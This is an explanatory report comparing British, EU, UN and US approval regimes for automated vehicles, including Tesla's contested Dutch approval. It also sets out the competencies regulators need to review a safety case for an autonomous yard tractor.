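The port's managers can approve a tractor that never leaves their yard. If its developer fits the same detector to a driverless van that will carry parts on public roads, who has to approve the van, and on what evidence, depends on the country. The table compares four sets of rules for road vehicles as they stood in early December 2026. Type approval, which appears in two of the columns, is approval of a design and covers every vehicle built to it.

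| | Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | EU: Regulation 2022/1426 | UN regulation on automated driving | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Transport secretary | One member state's type-approval authority | Type-approval authority of a participating country | The maker certifies its own vehicle; some states issue permits |
| What the developer submits | Ministers have yet to settle this | Hazard analysis, safety concept, test results | Safety case, test results, evidence of a safety management system | Nothing for federal approval in advance; states vary |
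| Is an argument required? | Not by the Act itself | In part: the maker must justify its safety concept | Yes | Not for federal certification |
| Conditions | Named places and circumstances; a responsible company | A stated operational design domain; a limit on numbers | A stated operational design domain; monitoring in use | Those in state permits |
| Change or withdrawal | Minister varies, suspends or withdraws; the company can appeal | Authority amends or withdraws | Authority amends or withdraws | Federal recall; states suspend permits |
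| Status | Main provisions not yet in force | In force | Agreed, not yet in force | In force |

### Britain's self-driving test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle that satisfies the "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if its developer intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to step in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State decides what is acceptable, with particular regard to the Statement of Safety Principles.

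A vehicle could qualify as self-driving on some roads but not others, so its authorisation has to name the locations and circumstances in which it qualifies. This gives the operational design domain legal force. The authorisation also has to state how someone switches the self-driving feature on and off, and whether a person must be in the vehicle to take over on request.

Each authorisation needs a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to meet its obligations. If the van travels with nobody inside in charge of it, the Act also provides for a licensed operator, who must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The developer could therefore need type approval for the van's technical standards, an authorisation for its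 driving and a licensed operator to run it.

The Act leaves the contents of an application to later regulations. In December 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on the process in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. When an earlier exercise asked what developers should submit, most of the 61 who answered wanted a safety case and test results, according to the UK government. Some respondents thought ministers would rely too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, and compared the plan unfavourably with driver licensing and medicines regulation. The Act's provisions on authorisation don't require an independent assessment, though nothing in the Act prevents one.

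The draft principles would usefully require any comparison between a vehicle and human drivers to use data from comparable places and a benchmark that represents sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. Waymo's published comparison would not meet that requirement, because it uses data from American streets and its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft, but in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) it asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

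An authorisation can end without the company's agreement if the vehicle breaches one of its requirements, no longer passes the self-driving test, or commits a traffic infraction. The last ground is surprisingly broad, because a vehicle can pass the test with a small risk of infractions, yet a single one lets the minister withdraw its authorisation. Presumably ministers will seldom do so for one minor infraction, such as misjudging an amber light, but the Act leaves that to their discretion.

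A minister who only suspects a problem can suspend the authorisation during an enquiry. Under the ordinary procedure in the Act's first schedule, the minister must give the company notice with reasons and consider its reply before acting. The company can then appeal to a tribunal, for example because the decision was unreasonable or was based on a factual error.

The company's duties continue after approval. Regulations can require it to collect and share data, and ministers can demand information to check that its vehicles still pass the test. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be an offence. Ministers must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, including whether the fleet meets the principles.

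Ministers cannot yet authorise any vehicle, because both Houses of Parliament must first approve the principles. Consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government expects the whole framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found it unused in September. The London service Popa describes uses cars from the British company Wayve on Uber's platform. The cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human driver.

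### Type approval in the EU and under UN rules

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed national authorities to approve fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain, analyses the hazards and explains how the design controls them. The authority then audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks whether its simulations are credible and tests the vehicle in chosen traffic scenarios. Approval by one authority is valid across the EU, but each state still controls where such vehicles may drive. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical occurrences and submit regular performance reports.

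The maker must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure, but the maker can use another measure if it can defend the choice. The regulation doesn't prescribe a structure of claims, arguments and evidence.

The new UN regulation requires the developer to produce a structured safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The approval authority also examines the company's safety management and test methods. Like the British draft, the regulation uses the competent and careful driver as its general standard. Once the system is in use, the developer must keep monitoring it and report on its performance. Countries agreed on the regulation in mid-2026, and the UK government expects it to come into force in early 2027.

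Authorities still have to turn the standard of a "careful and competent driver" into something they can test. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has considered defining such a driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for human learners. In both approaches, an assessor can mark observable behaviour.

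Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept one another's approvals, so a company does not have to repeat the same examination in every market. A careless examination in one country could therefore put the van on roads in many others.

### Eriksson's laboratory on the road

Magnus Eriksson (2026), of Lund University, argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the purpose of European type approval has changed, and that regulators cannot fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave in traffic. He identifies three responses in Regulation 2022/1426: operational design domains restrict where the vehicle drives, scenario tests judge its overall behaviour instead of the workings of its components, and road tests and surveillance after sale make testing and deployment harder to tell apart. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that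 regulators and makers instead keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after vehicles reach the market, with the public as subjects of a continuing experiment.

A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show, from operation alone, that its vehicles cause no more than one death per 10 million hours. The law firm Pinsent Masons has noted that EU approval of fully automated vehicles falls under the rules for small series, which as adopted allowed 1,500 cars of one type a year. If each car drives 4,000 hours a year, the first 1,500 would take five years to reach 30 million hours. Adding another 1,500 at the start of each year would cut that to a little under three years. Either way, the cars would be on public roads for years before their record could confirm the death rate.

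But the same arithmetic applies to every approver, so the realistic options are to refuse all such vehicles or to limit the harm they can do while evidence accumulates. Capping the number of vehicles limits that harm. If the 1,500 cars were ten times as dangerous as the indicative rate, they would be expected to kill six people in the first year, compared with 400 for a fleet of 100,000.

Eriksson's stronger point is that the people around the cars have not agreed to take part. A medical trial normally has volunteers, a fixed plan and rules for stopping early. European type approval includes reporting duties and powers to withdraw approval, but a pedestrian cannot opt out. His argument is about how the rules distribute uncertainty and responsibility, and it does not show that approved vehicles have injured more people than human drivers would have.

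### Self-certification and state permits in America

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects afterwards and can order a recall. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles.

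States decide whether the van may use their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering vehicles to the public. A second agency licenses passenger services. Texas relies more on a company's own statements that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure.

On 2 October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles because it judged the vehicles unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. The permit process had not screened out the fault, but the power to suspend permits let the state take the cars off the road in about three weeks.

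This system let Waymo gather the mileage that now supports its safety record. It also lets a company with a less safe vehicle operate in the same way, and outsiders may learn how safe a vehicle is only from its crashes.

### Tesla's European approval

The most disputed European decision of 2026 concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, which is a driver assistance system and not an autonomous one. It steers, brakes and chooses its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. According to RDW, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the system becomes temporarily unavailable. The dispute matters for autonomous vehicles because regulators had to judge a learned system that did not fit their rules.

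RDW granted Tesla's system provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of examination on a test track and public roads. RDW used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, a procedure for new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The applicant must show that the technology provides at least the level of safety that those requirements do. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), Tesla's system conflicts with them because drivers can take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads as well as motorways, the car can match its speed to other traffic when it is unsure of the limit, and one learned system does work that the rules assign to separate functions.

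The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU states could recognise it without waiting for an EU-wide decision. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, according to *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to ministers from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group that campaigns for safer roads. By early December the count had reached twelve states, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

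Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, viewed the system positively overall and accepted that it often makes safer decisions than a person. Its doubts were mostly about the driver, whose supervision is the main safeguard. To correct a sudden mistake, the driver must first take hold of a steering wheel that the system may be turning. If that adds half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres. Traficom also asked how the car overtakes on winding roads, where its cameras cannot see far ahead, and how well a driver could recover control on a slippery surface.

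Drivers could also set the car to exceed the speed limit it had detected by up to 50 per cent. On an 80 km/h road, that would allow 120 km/h and make the braking distance 2.25 times as long. Tesla argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic, and that drivers needed some freedom when the system misread a sign. Vimal (2026) reported in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software* that Sweden's transport administration urged other states to reject the system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to speed.

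Jakobi reports that in the autumn Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving, cut the permitted excess over the speed limit to 10 per cent and made it reset to zero whenever the car starts. Above 130 km/h drivers must hold the wheel, and warnings about inattention come earlier. At 88 km/h on the same 80 km/h road, the braking distance is 1.21 times as long as at the limit. This is a large improvement, but less than the Swedes had asked for.

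Tesla told regulators that its Full Self-Driving system prevents deaths. Three Reuters journalists asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine Tesla's studies, and their findings appear in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The European study compared cars driven with the system by Tesla's own engineering drivers with cars driven manually by ordinary owners, so any difference could come from the drivers. The engineers had also driven only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, while the owners had driven hundreds of millions.

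Even 500,000 miles without a crash would prove little. By the rule of three, that record would only exclude rates above one crash per 167,000 miles. American drivers had one reported crash per 526,000 miles in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, so the record would be consistent with a system that crashes three times as often as those drivers. It would be much weaker evidence about the rate of deaths.

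Instead of crashes, Tesla measured substitutes such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and infrequent use of the indicators. The researchers thought hard braking could be a useful sign of danger but considered honking and indicator use poor ones. None of the seven found evidence in the study that the system prevents fatal crashes. This doesn't show that the system causes them, and RDW had done its own testing. But ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) asked RDW to publish evidence for its statement that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". The letter cited American research that found no convincing benefit from assisted driving beyond that of automatic emergency braking and similar features.

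ETSC also cited American investigations. NHTSA was examining whether the system detects when glare or another problem impairs its cameras, and whether it stops at red lights. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. RDW, however, states that the European and American versions of Tesla's software are not comparable. If so, Tesla's American mileage is also weak evidence that the European version is safe.

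Emails that Reuters obtained show that Tesla tried to make the Dutch regulator RDW's FSD review less intensive and, with some success, to set the terms and methods of testing. Tesla also objected to a €365,000 bill (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). RDW staff often replied in conciliatory terms and wrote of "shared" objectives, which worried five vehicle regulation experts who read the exchanges. RDW says that contact with a manufacturer is routine and does not affect its independence.

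The emails show that Tesla applied pressure, but not that RDW reached the wrong decision. A regulator has to talk to the maker to understand a complex product. The larger weakness is that a maker needs only one national authority to sponsor its application, and other states then rely heavily on that authority's work. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that Tesla asked Swedish officials for approval four days after the Dutch decision, before they had reviewed any documents. If a state recognises an approval that quickly, the system gets no additional examination.

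EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles held no vote at two earlier meetings and that its next meeting has moved from 1 to 15 December. The twelve states that Jakobi counted would not be enough even if they all voted in favour. Germany, the most populous member, had not recognised the approval by early December, although its transport minister had backed fast EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

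A vote may take place on 15 December, but the European Commission has written that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary first. The Dutch submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Matta reports in *Tesla FSD* (2026) that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, still hopes for approval in December. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

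Once the Commission authorises technology under Article 39, it has to start adapting the general rules to allow it. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. ETSC objects that the committee is therefore making policy for all assisted driving behind closed doors, with no formal way for outsiders to question the evidence. Review by other states has nevertheless led to changes that were not in the first approval, such as the lower speed allowance.

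### Nuclear sites, defence, machinery and medicine

Other sectors answer the same five questions differently, and some have rules for problems that road regulators have only begun to face.

| | Nuclear sites in Britain | British defence | Learned safety functions in EU machinery | Learning medical software in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Office for Nuclear Regulation | A named duty holder | An independent assessment body certifies; the maker then declares conformity | Food and Drug Administration |
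| What the applicant submits | Safety case | Safety case | Technical file with a risk assessment | Evidence on the device and, optionally, a plan for changing it |
| Is an argument required? | Yes | Yes | Not as a safety case | Not generally |
| Conditions | Site licence and operating limits | Limits on how the forces use the equipment | Use as the maker's instructions describe | Changes stay within the agreed plan |
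| Change or withdrawal | Checks rise with the risk of the change; the regulator can order a shutdown | Duty holder can stop the activity | Reassessment after a significant change | New application for changes outside the plan; recall |

A British nuclear operator writes its own safety case and remains responsible for it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines selected parts and can hold the project at stages such as construction and start-up until it is satisfied. The operator grades later modifications by how much harm a mistake could do. It can approve minor ones itself but needs the regulator's agreement for the most serious. The operator also has to review the whole case periodically, usually every ten years, even if the plant has barely changed. The grading would suit the tractor's detector well, but a ten-year review cycle would be far too slow for it.

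The Ministry of Defence assigns the approval decision to a senior officer or official, who since the Nimrod inquiry has been personally accountable for the risk to life from an activity such as flying a drone. This duty holder must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, refer it to someone more senior if it is still too high for them to accept, and stop the activity if necessary. Defence regulators check the arrangements. But the duty holder belongs to the organisation that wants the equipment, and this system was already in place when Watchkeeper entered service.

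If the developer sold the yard tractor to a port in Rotterdam, the EU's Machinery Regulation would apply from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machines themselves but need an independent body for six categories, two of which concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Those two would clearly cover a person detector that kept learning while the tractor worked. It is less clear whether they cover one that the developer trains beforehand and leaves unchanged until the next release. If they don't, the developer might be able to assess the detector without an independent body, although someone standing behind a trailer would face the same danger either way.

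The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed process for handling monthly retraining. The maker of a device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

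A similar plan for the tractor might allow the developer to retrain the detector on new pictures from the yard, provided that each version passes tests on pictures not used in training and misses no more crouching people than the last. It would not cover raising the speed limit from 20 to 30 km/h, which would more than double the braking distance. The regulator would examine the method of change once instead of every version. That saves a great deal of work, but it makes the regulator more reliant on the plan's tests. If none of them included a person carrying a sheet of plywood, every monthly version could pass even if it failed to detect such a person.

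## What must a regulator know to judge a case?

A regulator could only find out that no test includes a worker carrying plywood if someone on its staff thought to look. That takes several kinds of knowledge and skill.

There is no agreed list of the competencies people need to review autonomous systems. The closest model is a 2014 safety report for nuclear regulators from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It sorts a regulator's competencies into four groups: law and internal rules, technical disciplines, regulatory practices such as review and inspection, and personal qualities such as analytical thinking. It defines review as examining a safety case and judging both the documents and the process that produced them. The technical disciplines it lists include software reliability but not machine learning.

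Three newer sources help to fill that gap. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists six areas of knowledge for people who operate AI systems, not for regulators. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester on 2 September 2024, where six British bodies responsible for workplaces, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment described the evidence they expect in a case for an inspection robot. In *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, Osborne and Nicholson argue that existing competence frameworks do not suit such systems, but that nobody can yet confidently recommend a replacement. Their research programme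 at York asked its project teams every quarter which skills their work required, and most teams could not say.

The eight competencies below combine these sources. They are a reasonable starting point for the tractor, not a recognised standard.

### Reasoning, data and statistics

A reviewer needs skill in reasoning and argument for every part of a case. At each step, the reviewer should ask whether all the supporting statements could be true and the claim above them still be false. The best way to answer is to try to construct an example, such as the trailer that cuts a corner and hits someone the tractor has detected. The reviewer also has to look for unstated premises. The bodies at the Manchester workshop wanted a case to state its assumptions about the system's abilities and its surroundings.

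When a detector relies on machine learning, it helps to ask how the test pictures differ from what the detector will encounter in use. NCC Group wants developers to show that their data are relevant, trustworthy and sufficient. If the camera crew filmed only in summer, the training and test sets both lack winter pictures, and a high score shows only that the network works on summer ones.

The reviewer must also know which ordinary software testing practices do not work for neural networks. Testers usually concentrate on boundary values because they can predict how a conventional program behaves between them. A neural network can fail far from any boundary, so a detector that recognises a kneeling worker at 5 metres and at 20 may still miss one at 12. Some networks also output a confidence figure with each answer, but NCC Group finds little evidence that these figures match the probability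 of being right and advises against relying on them in operation.

Statistics is a separate skill, because someone can understand neural networks and still misread a rate. A reviewer might ask whether the mix of conditions in the tests matches the mix in use. Suppose the detector misses 1.5 per cent of people on wet nights and nobody at other times. If half the test approaches take place on wet nights, the overall miss rate in the tests is 0.75 per cent. In the yard, where wet nights account for 5 per cent of approaches, it would be 0.075 per cent. If wet nights made up only 0.5 per cent of the test approaches, the test figure would be 0.0075 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the yard. The reviewer has to know to ask for the miss rate in each condition separately.

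### The site and the people on it

A reviewer who knows the operating domain can ask what the description of a yard leaves out. The best way to check is to visit during the night shift and talk to the workers. At the Manchester workshop, the railway group pointed out that a robot has to cope with trespassers, whom human-operated systems often manage better. Participants also raised the danger of giving a robot new tasks outside its original safety limits. A reviewer who knows only the standard methods may miss such problems. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Autonomous systems* (2023), the record of an earlier workshop, warns that many regulators still rely on hazard analysis that assumes predictable behaviour, which is likely to give wrong results for all but trivial autonomous systems.

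A developer may have commercial reasons to describe the domain in a particular way. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an opinion piece by one of its consultants, warns that companies may play down a system's limits in their marketing and then emphasise them after an accident. A regulator can easily check for this by comparing the safety case with the sales brochure.

A regulator needs to know how the supervisor would notice that something was wrong and what they could do in the time left. NCC Group divides recovery from an error into steps, including noticing that something may be wrong, telling someone who can act, confirming the error, finding its cause, containing the harm and correcting the fault. A plan can fail at the first step. If the detector misses a worker, a supervisor who sees only the detector's output sees an empty lane. Listing "monitors the tractors" in a job description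 is therefore poor evidence that the supervisor would notice an error. A trial in which ordinary operators face a fault without warning is much better evidence. NCC Group also warns that organisations sometimes include a person mainly as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors that they had little chance of catching.

### Security, the organisation and the law

A reviewer with some knowledge of cybersecurity would ask who could change what the tractor senses or does, and how the port would find out. An intruder might alter the software, dazzle the laser scanner or jam the satellite signal. The developer may also have started from another company's trained network, which could contain a hidden weakness that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances. *Goal-Based Regulation* argues that the description of the operating domain should cover hostile acts as well as weather. It also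 argues that a regulator learns little from watching one authorised attempt to break in. The regulator can learn more by checking afterwards how the company ranked the weaknesses, who decided which to fix and whether anyone tested the fixes.

In an organisational audit, the auditor checks how a company works in practice. A good first request is "Show me a problem that delayed a release." If the developer has retrained the detector every month for two years and cannot name one, its internal reviews may never hold up a release. The auditor can then pick one release and trace it through the records. NCC Group expects developers to control the data, the training process and the finished network, because even the order of the training images can affect the result.

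An audit cannot replace technical review. Osborne and Nicholson cite John Downer's 2010 study of America's Federal Aviation Administration, which found that the agency quietly assesses the people who build aeroplanes instead of the aeroplanes themselves. That may work where the builders have decades of experience with similar designs, but a careful, honest developer of a new kind of detector could still overlook a whole category of people.

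On law and ethics, the reviewer should ask what test the law sets, what conditions the regulator may attach to an approval, and who bears the remaining risk. The IAEA expects staff to know the regulator's powers, the restrictions it can impose and the rights of everyone affected. A reviewer who doesn't know these may think the only options are to approve or refuse, when the law would also allow approval for daylight use only. The Manchester bodies also wanted people to be able to challenge a harmful decision by an AI system and obtain redress. In the yard, the reviewer would need to find out whom an injured lorry driver could complain to, and whether the tractor's records would show what happened.

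### Three faults in the tractor's case

Suppose the law required a regulator to approve the yard tractor, and the developer submitted a case for its latest detector. The developer reports 13,200 test approaches without a miss, with separate totals for each kind of light and each kind of weather. The totals of 2,400 approaches at night and 3,600 in rain both look ample, but night has 1,200 fewer than every other kind of light. The reviewer asks for the number in each combination of light and weather and finds none for rain at night. The camera crew had filmed all its night pictures in a dry fortnight, so the training data have the same gap.

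Finding the gap took competence in machine learning and data, and seeing why it matters took knowledge of the operating domain. An earlier version of the detector missed 1.5 per cent of people in ordinary clothes on wet nights. If the current version missed the same share of people on wet nights, it would miss about one person in 1,300 overall, 30 times its allowance of one in 40,000.

The developer offers to film the missing 1,200 approaches. Even if the detector missed nobody in them, the regulator could conclude from the rule of three only that it misses fewer than one person in 400 on wet nights, which could still mean one missed person in 8,000 overall. The regulator could instead approve the tractor for all conditions except wet nights, if the law allows such a restriction and the developer can show that the tractor recognises rain after dark and stops safely.

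Another claim in the case is that the tractors injure at most one person per 100,000 hours, because the same model ran for 300,000 hours at another port without hurting anyone. The calculation is correct for that port, but fences there keep staff out of most lanes. Someone gets in a tractor's path only once every 100 hours there, compared with once every ten hours in this yard. The record therefore covers about 3,000 such encounters. It supports a limit of one injury per 1,000 encounters, which in this yard means one per 10,000 hours, ten times the claimed rate.

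The reviewer used knowledge of statistics to ask whether hours were the right unit, and knowledge of the operating domain to identify the fences. Even the corrected figure holds only if each approach is equally dangerous at both ports, which would not be true if the other port had better lighting. NCC Group notes that safety engineers already face similar problems when they use operating experience to justify conventional equipment, so an experienced regulator may find this fault easier to recognise than the gap in the pictures.

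The third fault is the assumption that the camera and the laser scanner fail independently. Multiplying their miss rates gives the case's figure of one approach in a million in which both miss the same person. But the wiring diagram shows that they share a power supply. When the voltage dips, both sensors take two seconds to restart, and the computer carries on using their last readings. At 20 km/h the tractor covers 11 metres in that time. If a dip coincides with one approach in 50,000, both sensors will miss a person about once in 47,600 approaches, 21 times the case's figure.

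A reviewer who is competent in reasoning will ask what supports the word "independent". Someone also has to read the wiring diagram, which takes ordinary electrical engineering, one of the IAEA's technical disciplines. A team of only AI specialists might well have accepted the one-in-a-million figure. The Manchester bodies expected validation tests to demonstrate that the AI is independent of the safety system. For the tractor, such a test could be as simple as lowering the voltage and watching what happens.

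The shared supply is one example of a common cause of failure, and a machine that learns can have others that don't appear on a wiring diagram. All fifty tractors use the same detector, so a mistake in its training data affects every one of them. Training several versions on different subsets of the data might make them fail in different ways, but NCC Group warns that the effect is unpredictable and that the developer would have to test each version again.

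After finding three faults, the regulator should also ask, as part of an organisational audit, whether the developer's own assessor had noticed any of them. If the assessor reported the shared power supply and nobody acted, the problem lies in how the company makes decisions, and correcting the wiring would not solve it. If the assessor missed all three, the regulator has less reason to trust the parts of the case it did not examine itself.

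### What one reviewer needs and what a team needs

Few people could have found all three faults alone. The IAEA's *Quadrant Model* says that each person and each group in a regulator needs a combination of competencies at a suitable level. The IAEA's safety report suggests three levels: basic (general competence), medium (enough for routine cases) and high (enough for more sophisticated ones). For the tractor, it would be sensible for every reviewer to have at least a medium level in reasoning and a basic level in the other seven competencies. The team would also need someone with a high level in each competency where the case is unusual, which here certainly includes machine learning, statistics and the operating domain.

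Everyone needs the basic level because otherwise the team may miss the significance of a specialist's finding. The machine learning specialist might see one empty combination out of twelve and consider it a small gap. A colleague who knows how much of the winter's work happens on wet nights might never open the data tables. Osborne and Nicholson point out that a team's competency depends on how its members work together as well as on their individual competencies. A regulator could hire eight excellent specialists and still miss the fault if each reviewed a separate chapter.

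A regulator needs less knowledge to judge a detector than a developer needs to build one. The IAEA uses the term "knowledgeable customer" for someone who can specify what a contractor should do, supervise the work and review the result. The IAEA is referring to the regulator's own contractors, but the term also fits a reviewer assessing a developer's evidence. The table applies this idea to the tractor.

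| Competency | Every reviewer should be able to | Someone on the team should be able to | Only the developer needs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and argument | Notice a step that does not follow | Argue the opposite case | Write the whole case |
| Machine learning and data | Ask which conditions the data lack | Recount the data and repeat some tests | Design and train the detector |
| Statistics | Ask where a rate came from | Recalculate it, with its uncertainty | Plan and run the trials |
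| Operating domain | Compare the description with the site | Judge which omissions matter | Make the tractor recognise its limits |
| Human factors | Ask how an operator would notice a fault | Judge a trial with real operators | Design the controls |
| Cybersecurity | Ask who can change the software | Judge whether a security test was broad enough | Build the defences |
| Organisational audit | Check what happened to each open problem | Interview staff and trace a decision | Run the safety management system |
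| Law and ethics | State the legal test | Draft conditions that would survive an appeal | Show that the tractor complies |

Judging and building overlap more than the table suggests. A person who has never trained a network may not know the usual shortcuts, such as looking at the test failures, retraining on similar pictures and reporting the new score as if the test were still independent. At least one member of the team should therefore have experience training networks. But someone who has only built detectors may not be used to asking whether a score measures the right thing, because developers learn to improve the score.

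Reviewers' knowledge also goes out of date. Osborne and Nicholson cite research estimating that skills have a half-life of about five years, and more technical skills two and a half. At the second rate, three-quarters of what a reviewer learned about neural networks in 2021 would have lost its value by 2026. These averages are rough, and logic and statistics surely last longer than knowledge of a particular kind of network. But they suggest that a regulator should recheck its machine learning expertise more often than its knowledge of the law.

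### What EU law requires of assessors

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this list a legal requirement. Article 70 requires member states to give their national authorities enough permanently available staff. Between them, the staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety. They must also know the relevant standards and legal requirements. Each state must reassess these needs every year.

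Article 70 covers machine learning, cybersecurity and law well. It does not mention reasoning about an argument, statistics, human factors or organisational audit, and it refers to the operating domain only indirectly, through risks to health and safety. An authority could meet the wording of Article 70 without having anyone who would question whether a failure rate measured at one port applies at another.

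Article 31 covers notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. They must be independent of the company whose system they assess, and their assessors must not take part in designing, developing or selling such systems. They need permanent administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data. A notified body may use outside experts, but it must have enough competence to evaluate their work, much like the IAEA's knowledgeable customer.

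The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act but did not change these staffing requirements. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) leaves Article 31 unchanged, and in Article 70 it replaces only the paragraph on giving advice to companies. The staffing requirements have applied since August 2025, although the amendment postponed most duties for makers of high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

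The amendment adds an annex of codes for recording which kinds of product and technology each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers machine learning that processes images and video, and another covers systems that learn from their environment. A body must state which codes it is applying for, which should prevent a specialist in text analysis from certifying a camera system. Bodies already approved under certain product laws can assess AI in those products if someone has checked their independence and competence against four paragraphs of Article 31. They must apply for full designation under the Act within 18 months of its amendment.

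Articles 31 and 70 do not apply directly to whoever assesses the yard tractor, because the amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act where only a few other articles apply. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's articles on matters such as risk management, data quality and monitoring after sale, which concern the machine and its maker rather than the assessor's staff. The Machinery Regulation requires assessment bodies to have staff with suitable technical knowledge and experience, but it has no list of AI expertise comparable to the Act's.

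The same is true of the developer's van, because that part of the Act already listed road vehicles, along with trains and civil aircraft. The EU's most detailed legal list of what AI regulators' staff must know therefore does not bind the authorities that approve most of the autonomous machines that could run a person over.

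## Have regulators had the expertise they needed?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every new American airliner, but it has long lacked the staff and knowledge to check a design in full. Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) that the agency copes by judging the people who build the aircraft. His argument is best known from its journal version, *Trust and technology* (2010).

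### Judging the builders

Downer's example is one of the simpler tests, in which engineers fire birds into a running jet engine. The FAA sets the speed at 200 knots, roughly that of an airliner taking off or landing. Critics pointed out that airliners may fly at 250 knots at the heights where they meet birds. The FAA replied that a slower bird does more harm, because each fan blade then cuts off a heavier slice of it. The pilots' association doubted that anyone had proved this. Settling the speed for this one test of one aircraft part takes knowledge of birds, statistics and how metal breaks.

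The FAA therefore authorises engineers employed by the manufacturer to check designs on its behalf, a practice that Congress first allowed in the 1920s. These designees usually have 15 to 20 years' experience. Between 1980 and 1992 their number rose by 330 per cent while the FAA's own certification staff grew by 31 per cent, which raised the ratio of designees to FAA staff from three to one to about eleven to one. Congress's auditors estimated in 1993 that designees did 90 to 95 per cent of the work. Their share was highest on the newest technology. The FAA delegated practically everything on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough to comment on the test plans. Under a scheme to hire specialists, the FAA identified 23 fields in which it needed one, but it had filled only eight posts.

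The regulator is left to decide whom to trust. Downer argues that this takes only enough expertise to talk with the designers, even if the regulator couldn't do their work. An official who spends years in these conversations learns which engineers are respected by their peers and notices when those engineers are worried.

Trusting the builders is a reasonable substitute for expertise when they have made many similar machines and stand to lose heavily if one fails. Airliner makers meet both conditions fairly well. After a series of accidents to the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Airliners also fly often enough for a bad design to show up in their service record, which corrects mistaken trust. Few other technologies have that advantage, and *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that people can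 know jetliners in a way they cannot know nuclear reactors.

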